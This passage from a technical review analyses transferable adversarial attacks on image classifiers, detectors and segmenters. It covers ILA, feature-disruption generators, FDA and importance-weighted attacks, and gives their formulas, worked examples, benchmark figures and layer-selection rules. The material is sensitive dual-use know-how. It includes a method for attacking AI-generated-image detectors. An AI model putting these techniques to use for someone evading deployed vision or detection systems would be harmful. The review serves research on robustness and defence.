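$$L=-\,\alpha\,\frac{\lVert\Delta''\rVert}{\lVert\Delta'\rVert}-\frac{\Delta''}{\lVert\Delta''\rVert}\cdot\frac{\Delta'}{\lVert\Delta'\rVert}$$

The first term rewards size and the second rewards keeping the direction. (The published formula divides by ‖Δ″‖ twice in the second term, which looks like a misprint.) In the example, (6, 0) still scores higher when α is 1, but (3, 1.5) scores higher when α is 0.05.

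Huang and colleagues first tested ILA on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 as the surrogate. Twenty steps of I-FGSM reduced accuracy to 44.4 per cent on SENet18, 45.8 per cent on DenseNet121 and 58.6 per cent on GoogLeNet. Ten steps of I-FGSM followed by ten of ILA reduced it to 27.5, 27.7 and 35.8 per cent. The version with α lowered each figure by about another point, but the best α was different for each target, and a real attacker couldn't find it without testing on the target.

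ILA also improved an attack that hardly transferred at all. DeepFool is designed to find the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, and the same three targets kept 87 to 89 per cent accuracy on its images. After ILA, their accuracy fell to between 43.7 and 50.7 per cent. Some of this gain probably comes from ILA using more of the perturbation budget than DeepFool does.

On ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ILA lowered Inception-v4's accuracy from 50.2 to 26.7 per cent when it started from a diverse-inputs attack. The drop was smaller when it started from TAP, from 21.5 to 16.3 per cent, perhaps because TAP already pushes features away from their clean values.

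Huang and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the guide matters. They replaced the I-FGSM guide with a perturbation computed to fool all four of their CIFAR-10 networks at once, and ILA transferred better, especially when it attacked early layers. An attacker without access to the target networks couldn't compute such a guide, but the result suggests that several networks share a direction that I-FGSM only approximates.

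### Learning the direction from every step

ILA uses only the last image that the first attack produced. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, used the whole run. At each step t they recorded the displacement d_t at the chosen layer and the surrogate's cross-entropy loss ℓ_t. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the loss from the displacement:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{t}\big(w\cdot d_t-\ell_t\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

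The fitted weights w point in the feature direction along which the loss seems to rise fastest. They replace ILA's guide, and the attack maximises the dot product of w and the new displacement. The constant λ keeps the weights small, which is necessary because there are far more activations than recorded steps, of which there are only about ten.

When λ is very large, w points in the same direction as the sum of all the displacements, each multiplied by its loss. Suppose three steps produced displacements of (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3), with losses of 1, 2 and 4. The sum is (13, 14). ILA would use (2, 3) alone, so the earlier steps turn the direction by about nine degrees. With only one recorded step, the method reduces to ILA. Li and colleagues used the large-λ form for most tests. In one comparison, it averaged 79.38 per cent success, against 79.55 for the best λ.

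They tested on ten ImageNet classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 0.03 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. On average, I-FGSM fooled the targets on 25.25 per cent of images, ILA on 56.45 per cent and the new method on 60.42 per cent. Most of the gain over I-FGSM therefore came from enlarging the displacement in feature space, and the better direction added about four points. With a budget of 0.1, ILA and the new method performed almost equally, at 94.89 against 95.08 per cent. The new method also moved the surrogate's features further than ILA did, but raised its cross-entropy loss slightly less.

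ILA worked better when guided by images from early steps of the first attack than from late ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it transferred best after about ten steps of I-FGSM and worse after more. Li and colleagues infer that the early images fit the surrogate less closely. Without ILA, however, longer runs of I-FGSM transferred better in these tests, while Naseer and colleagues had found the opposite.

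Both methods get their direction from an attack on a classifier's output. ILA uses the label through the first adversarial image, and Li and colleagues use it again in the losses they fit. The surrogate's own prediction can serve as the label, but the direction is still tied to one classifier's task. The projection loss contains no label, so an attacker could start from DR or the VGG distance and remain task-agnostic throughout. Neither group tried this or attacked a detector or segmenter. Their results support attacking the middle layers for transfer between classifiers, but don't show whether these attacks transfer between tasks.

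### Generators trained on a middle layer

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image, often over 100 steps. An attacker can instead train a second network, a generator, to turn any image into an adversarial one. During training, the generator alters an image, a clipping step keeps every pixel change within the budget, and a frozen surrogate processes both the clean and the altered version. The gradient of the loss then updates the generator's weights instead of the pixels. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate, and each new image takes a single pass through the generator. This method also avoids the start problem, because even an untrained generator's output differs from the clean image.

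Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, trained such generators to maximise the squared distance between middle-layer features:

$$L_{\mathrm{feat}}=\lVert f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(\hat x)\rVert_F^2$$

Here x̂ is the generator's clipped output, and the F means the squared differences are summed over all positions and channels. The surrogates were five ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet152, Inception-v3, DenseNet121 and SqueezeNet. For each one, Nakka and Salzmann tried about five layers and kept the best.

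They compared their generators with two earlier kinds, GAP and CDA, whose losses depend on the classifier's output. To test transfer across tasks, they attacked four versions of the SSD detector, with VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 as backbones. The four averaged 62.7 mAP on the 4,952 clean images of the PASCAL VOC test set. The table gives their average score under attack with a budget of 16, over all five surrogates.

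| Training images | GAP | CDA | Nakka and Salzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.2 million) | 14.5 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Paintings (80,000) | 21.2 | 19.8 | 10.5 |
| Comics (40,000) | 22.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 |

GAP and CDA badly damage detectors even though they attack a classifier's output, so an attack can transfer between tasks without a loss on features. The feature loss helps most clearly when the training images are unlike the target's. Replacing ImageNet photographs with comics weakened CDA by almost seven points and the feature-based generators by less than one. With ImageNet images, the result also depends on the surrogate. CDA lowered mAP slightly more than the feature loss did with VGG-16 as the surrogate (to 9.7, against 10.2), and GAP lowered it more with Inception-v3 (to 13.0, against 14.5).

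A matching backbone gave no visible advantage. The generator trained on ImageNet images against DenseNet121 reduced the four detectors to between 2.9 and 6.4 mAP, although none of them has a DenseNet backbone. It damaged the VGG16 detector more than the generator trained against VGG-16 did (4.7 against 8.3 mAP). Xie and colleagues, by contrast, had found that perturbations transferred much more easily across tasks than across backbones. The larger budget and the training on many images are likelier reasons than the feature loss, which can't be the whole explanation because CDA's generator for DenseNet121 also reduced all four detectors to below 20 mAP.

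Nakka and Salzmann attribute the perturbations' success to "strong similarities" between the middle-layer features of different networks. They generated images of the patterns that most strongly activate individual filters, and these look alike across several architectures. The perturbations are repeating textures that resemble the patterns of the filters they disrupt most. This fits the explanation, but a strong repeating texture might disturb a convolutional network whatever its filters were. Random noise or shuffled perturbations could have checked this, but the detector comparison includes neither.

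Another experiment used a surrogate trained on chest X-rays. Generators trained against it on comics, paintings or X-rays changed the labels that ImageNet classifiers gave to 68.5 per cent of images on average, with a budget of 10. GAP changed 59.0 per cent and CDA 50.0 per cent. The result suggests that networks trained on very different images share features, but the evidence is weaker if the surrogate started from ImageNet weights, as medical networks often do, because some of its early filters may then be ImageNet filters.

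### Cosine losses and steadier generators

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, trained a similar generator to lower the cosine similarity between clean and altered features. They trained it for one pass through the 1.2 million ImageNet images, using VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet152 or DenseNet169 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. Two optional additions make the generator less dependent on ImageNet:

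- Random normalisation changes the brightness and contrast statistics of both images before the surrogate sees them. This imitates other datasets, whose statistics can be very different. The pixel values of ImageNet, for instance, have about twice the standard deviation of those in SVHN, a set of house numbers.
- Domain-agnostic attention averages the clean feature map over all its channels, and uses the result to weight each position in the loss. A single channel may respond to the background of an unfamiliar picture, but the average tends to pick out the object.

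The tasks that Zhang and colleagues call unknown are all classification tasks on other kinds of images, from CIFAR-10 to sets of bird species, car models and aircraft. They report average improvements over earlier attacks of up to 7.71 per cent on the coarse sets, such as CIFAR-10, and up to 25.91 per cent on the fine-grained ones. The results show that a perturbation can still work when the images and classes change, which is a smaller change than moving from a classifier to a detector.

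Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on other tasks in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*. They kept the loss on the surrogate's features but changed how the generator learns. They trained two copies of the generator, a student that learns by gradient and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. A second loss kept the activations in the student's early blocks close to the teacher's. They had observed that these blocks contain the outlines of objects, and that generators that preserve the outlines better also transfer better. The attacker uses the teacher after training.

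On other tasks, the consistency method adds little to what the feature loss achieves alone. A baseline generator, apparently that of Zhang and colleagues, reduced the segmenter DeepLabv3+ from 76.21 to 23.89 mIoU, and the consistency method lowered the score by a further 1.84 points. For SegFormer, a segmenter with a transformer backbone, the baseline reduced the score from 71.89 to 25.60 mIoU, and the consistency method lowered it by another 0.85 points. The baseline reduced the detectors Faster R-CNN and DETR from about 61 and 62 mAP to 28.43 and 21.01, and the consistency method lowered these scores by only 0.09 and 0.29 points more, differences that could easily be due to chance.

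*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-Supervised Vision Transformer Features* describes a generator that instead uses vision transformers trained without labels as surrogates. These transformers learn either by comparing images or by filling in hidden patches. The generator exploits both the features of overall structure that come from comparing images and the features of local texture that come from filling in patches.

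### Moving attention to the background

*Cross-Task Attack* (Zeng, Gong and Jiang, 2024) instead uses a generator designed to move a network's attention away from the parts of an image that matter. The paper measures attention with Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their effect on the predicted class's score. This produces a heatmap of the regions that support the prediction.

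For each training image, Zeng and colleagues compute one heatmap with a classifier (ResNet50), one with a detector (SSD) and one with a segmenter (U-Net). They average the three maps and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting it from 1 gives the anti-attention map B, which is high where the tasks pay little attention. The generator learns to make the altered image's heatmap A in ResNet50 match it, over all N pixels:

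$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big(B_{ij}-A_{ij}\big)^2$$

The combined map is an average of the three heatmaps, although Zeng and colleagues describe it as the union of the three attention regions. If the classifier's heatmap is 0.9 at some point and the other two are 0, the average is only 0.3, and the anti-attention value before rescaling is 0.7. The loss could then direct attention towards a region that the classifier relies on.

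The attack needs no human labels, but it isn't task-agnostic the way DR is, since it uses a ready-made model for each of the three tasks it was tested on. It is also only partly a feature disruption attack, because a Grad-CAM heatmap depends on the class score as well as the activations. The training images came from PASCAL VOC 2012, which was also used to train the target detectors and segmenters. All of this makes the test easier than attacking a system whose task and data the attacker doesn't know.

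The comparison is still useful because it includes random noise, DR and a strong label-based attack that combines four methods for improving transfer. The table gives mAP for the two detectors and mIoU for the two segmenters, at a budget of 16.

| Target | Clean | Random noise | DR | Combined label-based attack | Cross-Task Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 59.4 | 53.7 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 19.5 |
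| Faster R-CNN | 51.2 | 44.7 | 30.9 | 18.9 | 16.5 |
| DeepLabv3 | 76.3 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| FCN | 70.3 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 29.5 | 22.7 |

Every attack did far more damage than noise, so the size of the perturbation can't explain the results. The Cross-Task Attack was the strongest on all four targets, though with a budget of 10 its lead over the label-based attack shrank to half a point or less on Faster R-CNN and DeepLabv3. The label-based attack beat DR in every case, by 11 to 21 points, although Lu and colleagues had found DR stronger than the label-based attacks of its time. Newer methods of improving transfer, such as altering the image's frequencies during the attack, seem to have made up for the disadvantage of relying on a label, at least against these targets.

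Zeng and colleagues attribute DR's weakness to feature extractors that "vary greatly among different tasks and models", which contradicts Nakka and Salzmann's explanation for their own success. Zeng and colleagues' evidence is a set of heatmaps that look different for different tasks. But a heatmap shows which regions a network uses for its answer, and two networks could use different regions while computing very similar features. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, somewhat supports Nakka and Salzmann. It finds that in targeted attacks, where the attacker also chooses the wrong label, manipulating intermediate features consistently transfers better than manipulating logits, and it attributes this to the information that architectures share at that depth. Its evidence comes from classifiers, so it can't establish why DR did poorly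 on detectors and segmenters.

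## Suppressing the channels that support the prediction

A distance loss treats every activation alike, so an attack can use its allowed perturbation to strengthen the right answer. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) proposed the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), which lowers the activations that seem to support the network's current prediction and raises the others. Two later attacks, the Feature Importance-aware Attack and the Neuron Attribution-based Attack, have the same aim but use the correct label to decide which activations matter. Unlike FDA, they are therefore tied to one classifier's task.

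### Sorting activations by their clean values

FDA sorts the activations once, on the clean image. At each position in a feature map, it takes the mean over all channels. A channel above that mean counts as supporting the prediction at that position, and a channel below it does not. The attack then searches within the budget for an image x′ that increases

$$L_k=\log\lVert a_{\mathrm{low}}(x')\rVert_2-\log\lVert a_{\mathrm{high}}(x')\rVert_2$$

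Here a_high contains the activations of layer k that were above the mean on the clean image, and a_low contains those below it. The double bars denote the root of the sum of squares. Ganeshan and colleagues compute this loss at every nonlinearity in the network (such as the units that set negative activations to zero) and sum the results, whereas DR attacks a single layer. They concede that a high activation doesn't always support the prediction, but found this assumption a usable approximation. They also tried splitting at the median and at the mean of the middle half of the values, but the mean across channels worked best.

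Suppose the activations (5, 1, 1, 1) from the earlier examples belong to four channels at one position. Their mean is 2, so only the first channel counts as supporting. On the clean image, the loss is log √3 − log 5 = −1.06. If the attack changes the activations to (3, 2, 2, 2), the groups stay the same and the loss rises to log √12 − log 3 = 0.14.

The next table, again an independent calculation, compares this loss with the two earlier ones. As before, the four activations also serve as the logits of a four-class classifier, and the first class is the correct one. DR minimizes the standard deviation, while the other two attacks maximize their losses.

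| Feature map | Answer | Standard deviation | Squared distance from clean | FDA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 1, 1), clean | correct | 2 | 0 | −1.06 |
| (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | correct | 1 | 3 | −0.30 |
| (3, 2, 2, 2) | correct | 0.5 | 7 | 0.14 |
| (1, 3, 1, 1) | wrong | 1 | 20 | 1.20 |
| (9, 1, 1, 1) | correct | 4 | 16 | −1.65 |

Under DR, the best choice is (3, 2, 2, 2), which leaves the answer correct. The distance loss scores (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives the wrong answer, highest, but its second choice is (9, 1, 1, 1), which widens the correct class's lead. FDA also scores (1, 3, 1, 1) highest, but it scores (9, 1, 1, 1) below the clean map. FDA's ranking depends on fixing the groups in advance. If FDA sorted the activations again after the change to (1, 3, 1, 1), the 3 would count as supporting and the loss would be only −0.55.

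The example suits FDA because the strongest activation supports the correct class. With the weights (1, 2, 2, 2), FDA does no better than flattening, which also raised the correct logit. Changing the activations to (3, 2, 2, 2) raises that logit from 11 to 15.

The logarithms make the loss depend on the ratio of the two groups, so multiplying all the activations by the same number doesn't change the loss. A layer with large activations therefore can't dominate the sum over layers just because of its scale. The gradient is also usually nonzero on the clean image, so FDA doesn't need random noise to start.

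### Clean content left in the features

Ganeshan and colleagues designed FDA because they found that label-based attacks change a classifier's answer but leave much of the information about the clean image in its deep features. A head for another task that uses those features might therefore still work, and their test on a captioning model that shares the surrogate's backbone supports this.

Part of the evidence comes from feature inversion, which reconstructs a picture from a feature map by searching for an image whose features match it. A penalty keeps the result looking natural. With VGG-16, the picture recovered from the features of a PGD image looked remarkably like the one recovered from the clean image, while the picture recovered from an FDA image had lost most of the clean content by the later layers. A late layer of Inception-v3 showed the same difference between the two attacks.

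These few sample pictures don't prove that FDA erases the information. The adversarial image looks like the clean photograph and has exactly the features given to the inversion method, so a recognisable picture with those features always exists. FDA only makes such a picture hard for the search to find. That may be enough to fool a task head, which is no better prepared for such features than the inversion method.

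Ganeshan and colleagues also measured the change in the features just before the classification layer, and compared FDA with three versions of PGD:

- PGD-ML increases the loss on the label that the network itself finds most likely.
- PGD-LL pushes the image towards the label that the network finds least likely.
- PGD-CW raises the strongest competing logit above that of the predicted class.

With a budget of 8 and ten steps, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) on ResNet-152 was 0.81 for FDA, 0.60 for PGD-LL, 0.49 for PGD-ML and 0.37 for PGD-CW. The gap between FDA (0.55) and PGD-ML (0.51) was much smaller on Inception-v3. FDA also led on both networks in the average shift in the features' rank order, a measure less sensitive to a few extreme values. These results are unsurprising, since FDA attacks features and the PGD attacks target labels. The measurements were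 made on the network under attack, so they aren't evidence of transfer.

### How far the label moves

The fooling rate treats all mistakes alike. A classifier that calls a beagle a basset hound counts the same as one that calls it a teapot. Ganeshan and colleagues therefore introduced two metrics based on the order in which a classifier ranks its classes:

- New Label's Old Rank (NLOR) is the rank that the new answer had before the attack.
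- Old Label's New Rank (OLNR) is the rank that the original answer has after the attack.

If "teapot" ranked 700th for the clean photograph and comes first after the attack, NLOR is 700. If "beagle" drops from first place to third, OLNR is 3, so the network still ranks it highly. Both metrics are averages over the images whose predicted label changed, and a random reordering of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give about 500 for each. The table shows results for ResNet-152 with a budget of 4 and five steps.

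| Metric | PGD-ML | PGD-CW | PGD-LL | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate (per cent) | 99.50 | 99.60 | 88.15 | 97.69 |
| NLOR | 20.62 | 5.12 | 593.64 | 412.52 |
| OLNR | 247.22 | 21.84 | 89.58 | 380.04 |

PGD-CW has the highest fooling rate, but the class it promotes already ranked about fifth on average before the attack. PGD-LL promotes classes that had ranked much lower, but it leaves the original label among the top hundred. Only FDA both promotes a low-ranked class and pushes the original label far down the ranking. However, it leads on just one of these two measures and fools the network slightly less often than PGD-ML and PGD-CW.

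Gu and colleagues describe a related metric, the Interest Class Rank. For attacks meant to produce any wrong answer, it is the rank of the correct class after the attack.

### Averaging gradients over masked copies

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, object that a mean across channels can't separate features of the object from features peculiar to the surrogate. Their Feature Importance-aware Attack measures an activation's importance by the gradient of the correct label's logit, which tells how much that logit would rise if the activation rose slightly. On a single image, these gradients are noisy and often large in places where there is no object. The attack therefore averages them:

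1. Make 30 copies of the clean image and set about 30 per cent of the pixel values in each to zero, at random.
2. Run each copy through the surrogate and compute the gradient of the correct logit with respect to every activation in layer k.
3. Add the gradients from all the copies and scale the result to length 1. These are the importance weights.
4. Keep the weights fixed, and change the image to lower the weighted sum of its activations, using the momentum steps of MI-FGSM.

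In symbols, the weights and the loss to minimise are

$$\bar\Delta=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\, y_t(x\odot M_n)}{\partial f_k(x\odot M_n)},\qquad L(x')=\sum_i \bar\Delta_i\,f_k(x')_i$$

Here y_t is the logit of the correct label t, M_n is a random mask of zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies the image and mask element by element, and C is the length of the summed gradient. Minimising the loss lowers activations with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

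Wang and colleagues reason that masking changes an image's fine detail but preserves the object's shape and general texture. Gradients that depend on the object should therefore stay similar across masked copies, while those that depend on detail should vary and cancel out when averaged. Suppose one activation has gradients of 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 over four copies, and another has 1.5, −1.3, 1.2 and −1.4. The second looks more important on the first copy alone, but its average gradient is 0, while the other's is 1.

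In the ablation, an attack using averaged gradients transferred much better than one using only the clean image's gradient, so using a label doesn't by itself account for the gain. Masking half of the pixels spoiled the attack, probably because it also destroys the object's structure. Averaging over more copies of the image helped only up to a point.

The Feature Importance-aware Attack is closely related to the derivation behind DR. In that derivation's simplified classifier, the correct logit is w·a, and its gradient with respect to the activations is w. Without masks or scaling, the attack's loss is then the correct logit itself. The attack therefore lowers this logit directly, even for weights such as (1, 2, 2, 2), whereas DR was supposed to lower it as a side effect of flattening the activations. In a deep network, the weighted sum only linearly approximates how the correct logit depends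 on layer k.

### Attributing the output along a path

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, point out that gradients can miss important activations because of saturation. Suppose an activation *a* adds min(*a*, 2) to a logit, and *a* is 5 on the clean image. Changing *a* slightly has no effect on the logit, so the gradient is zero, but setting *a* to zero would lower the logit by 2.

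Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack instead follows the image from black to full brightness. It averages the gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the activation's total change. If the activation in the example rises steadily from 0 to 5, the gradient is 1 for the first two fifths of the path and 0 afterwards. The average is 0.4, and 0.4 × 5 gives the full contribution of 2. For activation a_j, the formula is

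$$A_j\approx\big(a_j(x)-a_j(0)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\Big(\frac{m}{n}\,x\Big)$$

where F is the network's output, a_j(0) is the activation for a black image, and n is 30.

This is a shortcut that needs only one gradient per step of the path. Computing a layer's exact attributions, which add up to the total change in the output between the black image and the clean one, takes a separate gradient for every activation, or nearly a million per step. The shortcut assumes that the output's sensitivity to an activation is uncorrelated with how fast the activation changes along the path. This holds in the example because the activation rises at a constant rate, but it may not hold in a real network.

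The attack then recomputes each A_j with the altered image x′ in place of x in the first factor, keeps the averaged gradient fixed, and minimises

$$L(x')=\sum_{A_j\ge 0}f_p(A_j)-\gamma\sum_{A_j<0}f_n(-A_j)$$

The functions f_p and f_n can emphasise large or small attributions, and γ weights the negative ones. Zhang and colleagues tried five kinds of function, including logarithms and squares, but leaving the attributions unchanged worked best. The best γ was 1, so raising the activations that count against the correct answer matters as much as lowering those that support it.

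With these settings, the loss is the sum of the attributions. The black image's activations are constant, so minimising this sum is the same as minimising a weighted sum of activations. Apart from scaling, the Neuron Attribution-based Attack's loss therefore differs from the Feature Importance-aware Attack's only in that it averages gradients over 30 darkened copies of the image instead of 30 masked ones.

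### Transfer between convolutional classifiers

Zhang and colleagues compared all of these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled the target. "Feature distance" is the attack by Naseer and colleagues.

| Surrogate → target | MI-FGSM | Feature distance | FDA | Feature Importance-aware | Neuron Attribution-based |
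|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | 41.1 | 61.3 | 42.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Inception-v4 → Inception-v3 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 → Inception-v4 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-152 → Inception-v4 | 47.5 | 70.9 | 84.1 | 81.6 | 85.0 |

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, label-based weights nearly doubled FDA's success rate. But with Inception-v4 and ResNet-152, FDA did slightly better than the Feature Importance-aware Attack and came within about one percentage point of the Neuron Attribution-based Attack, so the value of a label depends heavily on the surrogate. Wang and colleagues tested a reduced version of FDA, which they ran on one middle layer instead of every nonlinearity. Zhang and colleagues followed their protocol and seem to have done the same.

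The feature-distance baseline may be too weak as well. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Wang and colleagues found that it fooled Inception-v4 on 72.8 per cent of images, against 95.6 per cent for their own attack. In tests by Naseer and colleagues with the same surrogate, Inception-v4 had an error rate of 93.8 per cent. Their attack took up to 100 steps, each much larger than those in Wang and colleagues' test, which may explain most of the difference. If so, the advantage of importance weights for this pair of networks is about two percentage points instead of 23.

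The more recent benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, also with a budget of 16 and ten steps. Against Inception-v3, the Feature Importance-aware Attack succeeded on 40.2 per cent of images and the Neuron Attribution-based Attack on 38.2 per cent, hardly more than MI-FGSM's 37.4 per cent. These figures are far below those in the original papers, which used other surrogates and perhaps better-tuned layers. The benchmark does not include FDA.

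Several successors that change how the attack finds or uses its weights did much better against the same target:

- The Random Patch Attack masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels, and reached 76.3 per cent.
- The Pixel2Feature Attack perturbs the important features directly, several times over, and then searches for pixels that produce them. It reached 84.0 per cent.
- The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack takes its weights from images produced during an ordinary label-based attack, and tries to separate features peculiar to the surrogate from features that other networks share. It reached 84.8 per cent.

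Two attacks without importance weights did even better. Nakka and Salzmann's generator, which uses a plain feature distance, reached 98.8 per cent. An attack that averages label-based gradients over many random transformations and perturbations of the image reached 98.7 per cent. According to the benchmark, such different types of attack should not be compared directly, since an attacker could combine them.

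*NAT* (2025) gives another reason to choose activations carefully. It found that Nakka and Salzmann's generator strongly disrupted only one of the 512 neurons in the attacked layer and left about 83 per cent largely unaffected. The generator's squared-distance loss encourages this concentration, because moving one activation by 6 adds 36 to the loss, while moving four by 1.5 each adds only 9. *NAT* therefore trains generators to disrupt individual neurons. The finding also suggests that an attack can be effective without damaging most of a layer, since Nakka and Salzmann's generators had badly damaged detectors with several backbones.

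### Label-free and label-guided losses

FDA doesn't need a label. High activations count as "supporting" the prediction, but the prediction itself isn't part of the loss. Ganeshan and colleagues demonstrated this on a style-transfer network, which repaints a photograph in the style of a chosen painting. The network has no class scores, so PGD has no label loss to increase. FDA ran on it with its formula unchanged and visibly spoiled the sample outputs. DR doesn't need labels either, and Lu and colleagues list its independence from "labeling systems" among their main contributions.

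The Feature Importance-aware Attack, by contrast, defines importance by the logit of the correct label. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack almost certainly does too, although its formulas don't specify a class for the output F, because an attribution is computed for a single score and the algorithm takes the correct label as an input.

It is more informative to call FDA and DR label-free and the other two attacks label-guided, and not to count label-guided attacks as task-agnostic in the sense that Lu and colleagues intended. Label-guided attacks could be called task-agnostic in the literal sense that the attacker doesn't need to know the target's task, head or labels, but that definition would cover nearly every transfer attack, including PGD run on an ImageNet classifier to attack a detector.

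The difference could matter in a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle. If the label is "dog", a label-guided attack weakens the features that raise the dog score and strengthens those that lower it. The strengthened features may include the bicycle's, so a detector might miss the dog but still find the bicycle. FDA weakens the strongest channels at every position, including those on the bicycle. A text recogniser or a road-scene segmenter may depend even less than a detector on the features behind a single ImageNet label.

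Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested only ImageNet classifiers, so their results can't confirm this prediction. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of other attacks gives some reason to doubt it. A label-based attack damaged detectors and segmenters more than DR did, so relying on a label doesn't prevent an attack from transferring to other tasks.

*Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) applies importance weights to networks that judge whether a picture is AI-generated. This is still classification, and the attack computes its weights inside networks built for that task, so the paper doesn't show whether such attacks transfer between tasks either. An attacker with only an object classifier would have to assume that the features important for naming an object are also important for telling a real picture from a generated one.

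## Which layer to attack

An attack on a middle layer can fail if the layer is one step too deep. In *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, an early preprint on ILA, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) attacked GoogLeNet at 13 depths and tested the images on other CIFAR-10 classifiers. Images made by attacking layer 9, in their numbering, reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 35.2 per cent, while those made by attacking layer 10 reduced it only to 58.2 per cent. I-FGSM, the label-based attack that ILA started from, reduced it to 55.9 per cent.

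### Strength against generality

Layer choice is usually described as a trade-off. Networks probably have most in common in their early layers, where many learn filters for edges and colours, but a small pixel budget barely changes the activations there. Suppose a first-layer filter subtracts each pixel value from the one to its right, and the image has an edge where the values jump from 50 to 200, giving a response of 150. With a budget of 16, an attacker can raise the dark side to 66 and lower the bright side to 184, which still leaves a response of 118. Using a different loss cannot get around this limit. Deeper activations depend on many more pixels and on thresholds, so small changes can add up until a unit switches off. Nakka and Salzmann met the same limit when they trained generators to disturb early filters for horizontal and vertical stripes, and they needed a larger budget.

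An attack can easily change the features in late layers, but those features are specific to the surrogate's classes and how it represents them. The ILA preprint has data on this drawback. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 classifiers after an attack on ResNet18 at different depths, with a perturbation budget of about 4 and an I-FGSM image as the guide.

| Layer attacked in ResNet18 | ResNet18 (surrogate) | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
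|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 44.5 |
| First residual group | 15.4 | 42.6 | 43.8 | 51.1 |
| Second residual group | 12.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 |
| Third residual group | 7.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 36.1 |
| Fourth residual group | 5.5 | 42.4 | 43.2 | 57.0 |
| Class scores | 6.0 | 43.4 | 44.9 | 58.0 |

Moving the attack from the third group to the fourth hurts the surrogate slightly more, but the three targets recover by 15 to 21 points. The early layers fit the account less well. On every network, attacking the first convolution did more damage than attacking the first residual group, so the damage doesn't simply rise to a peak and then fall with depth.

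GoogLeNet is a bigger problem for the account. Its layer 3 is a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of layer 2's output and has no learned weights. Attacking layer 2 left ResNet18 at 58.3 per cent, and attacking layer 3 left it at 34.3. Layer 3 contains no features that layer 2 lacks, so how widely networks share features can't explain the 24-point difference. Perhaps much of the distortion from an attack on layer 2 is in activations that the pooling then discards. In DenseNet121, too, attacking each of the three transition layers, which shrink the grid by averaging, worked better than attacking the block just before it.

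### The sweep over VGG-16

Lu and colleagues compared layers by how much attacking each one harmed models built for other tasks. They ran DR on different convolutional layers of VGG-16, using validation images from PASCAL VOC 2012, and tested two detectors (YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN) and two segmenters (DeepLabv3 and FCN) on the attacked images. Attacks on the middle layers did more damage than attacks near the input or output. The standard deviation of the attacked feature map also fell most in the middle layers.

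They explain the pattern by how far the standard deviation can fall. In early layers, the pixel budget prevents a large drop. In layers near the output, the standard deviation is already small, so it can't fall much further. They therefore suggest that an attacker can find a good layer by watching how much the standard deviation drops during the attack. The main experiments target conv3-3 in VGG-16, the end of the first set of Inception modules (group A) in Inception-v3, and the end of the second bottleneck group in ResNet-152.

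This explanation depends only on how strongly DR changes each layer, and it would hold even if no two networks had a feature in common. The sweep therefore doesn't show whether attacks on middle layers transfer well because networks share those layers' features or because DR changes those layers the most. An experiment could separate the two by stopping the attack on each layer once the standard deviation had fallen by the same percentage, then comparing the damage to the targets.

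The size of the drop in standard deviation is also an unreliable guide, because it depends on the layer's scale. Multiplying all the weights and biases of one VGG-16 layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it makes the first layer's standard deviation, and any drop in it, ten times larger. A fall from 10 to 5 is larger than a fall from 1 to 0.1, although it removes only half the spread and the second removes 90 per cent. Dividing the drop by the starting standard deviation would avoid this problem.

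All four networks in the sweep are also targets in the main experiments, partly on the same dataset. The choice of conv3-3 therefore relied on some information that a black-box attacker would not have. This matters less if selecting by the drop in standard deviation would have led to the same layer, since an attacker can measure that drop on the surrogate.

### Choosing from the surrogate alone

ILA, which enlarges the feature displacement caused by an existing adversarial image (the guide), comes with a more explicit rule. Huang and colleagues define the disturbance at layer l as the size of the new displacement divided by the size of the guide's:

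$$f(l)=\frac{\lVert\Delta''_l\rVert}{\lVert\Delta'_l\rVert}$$

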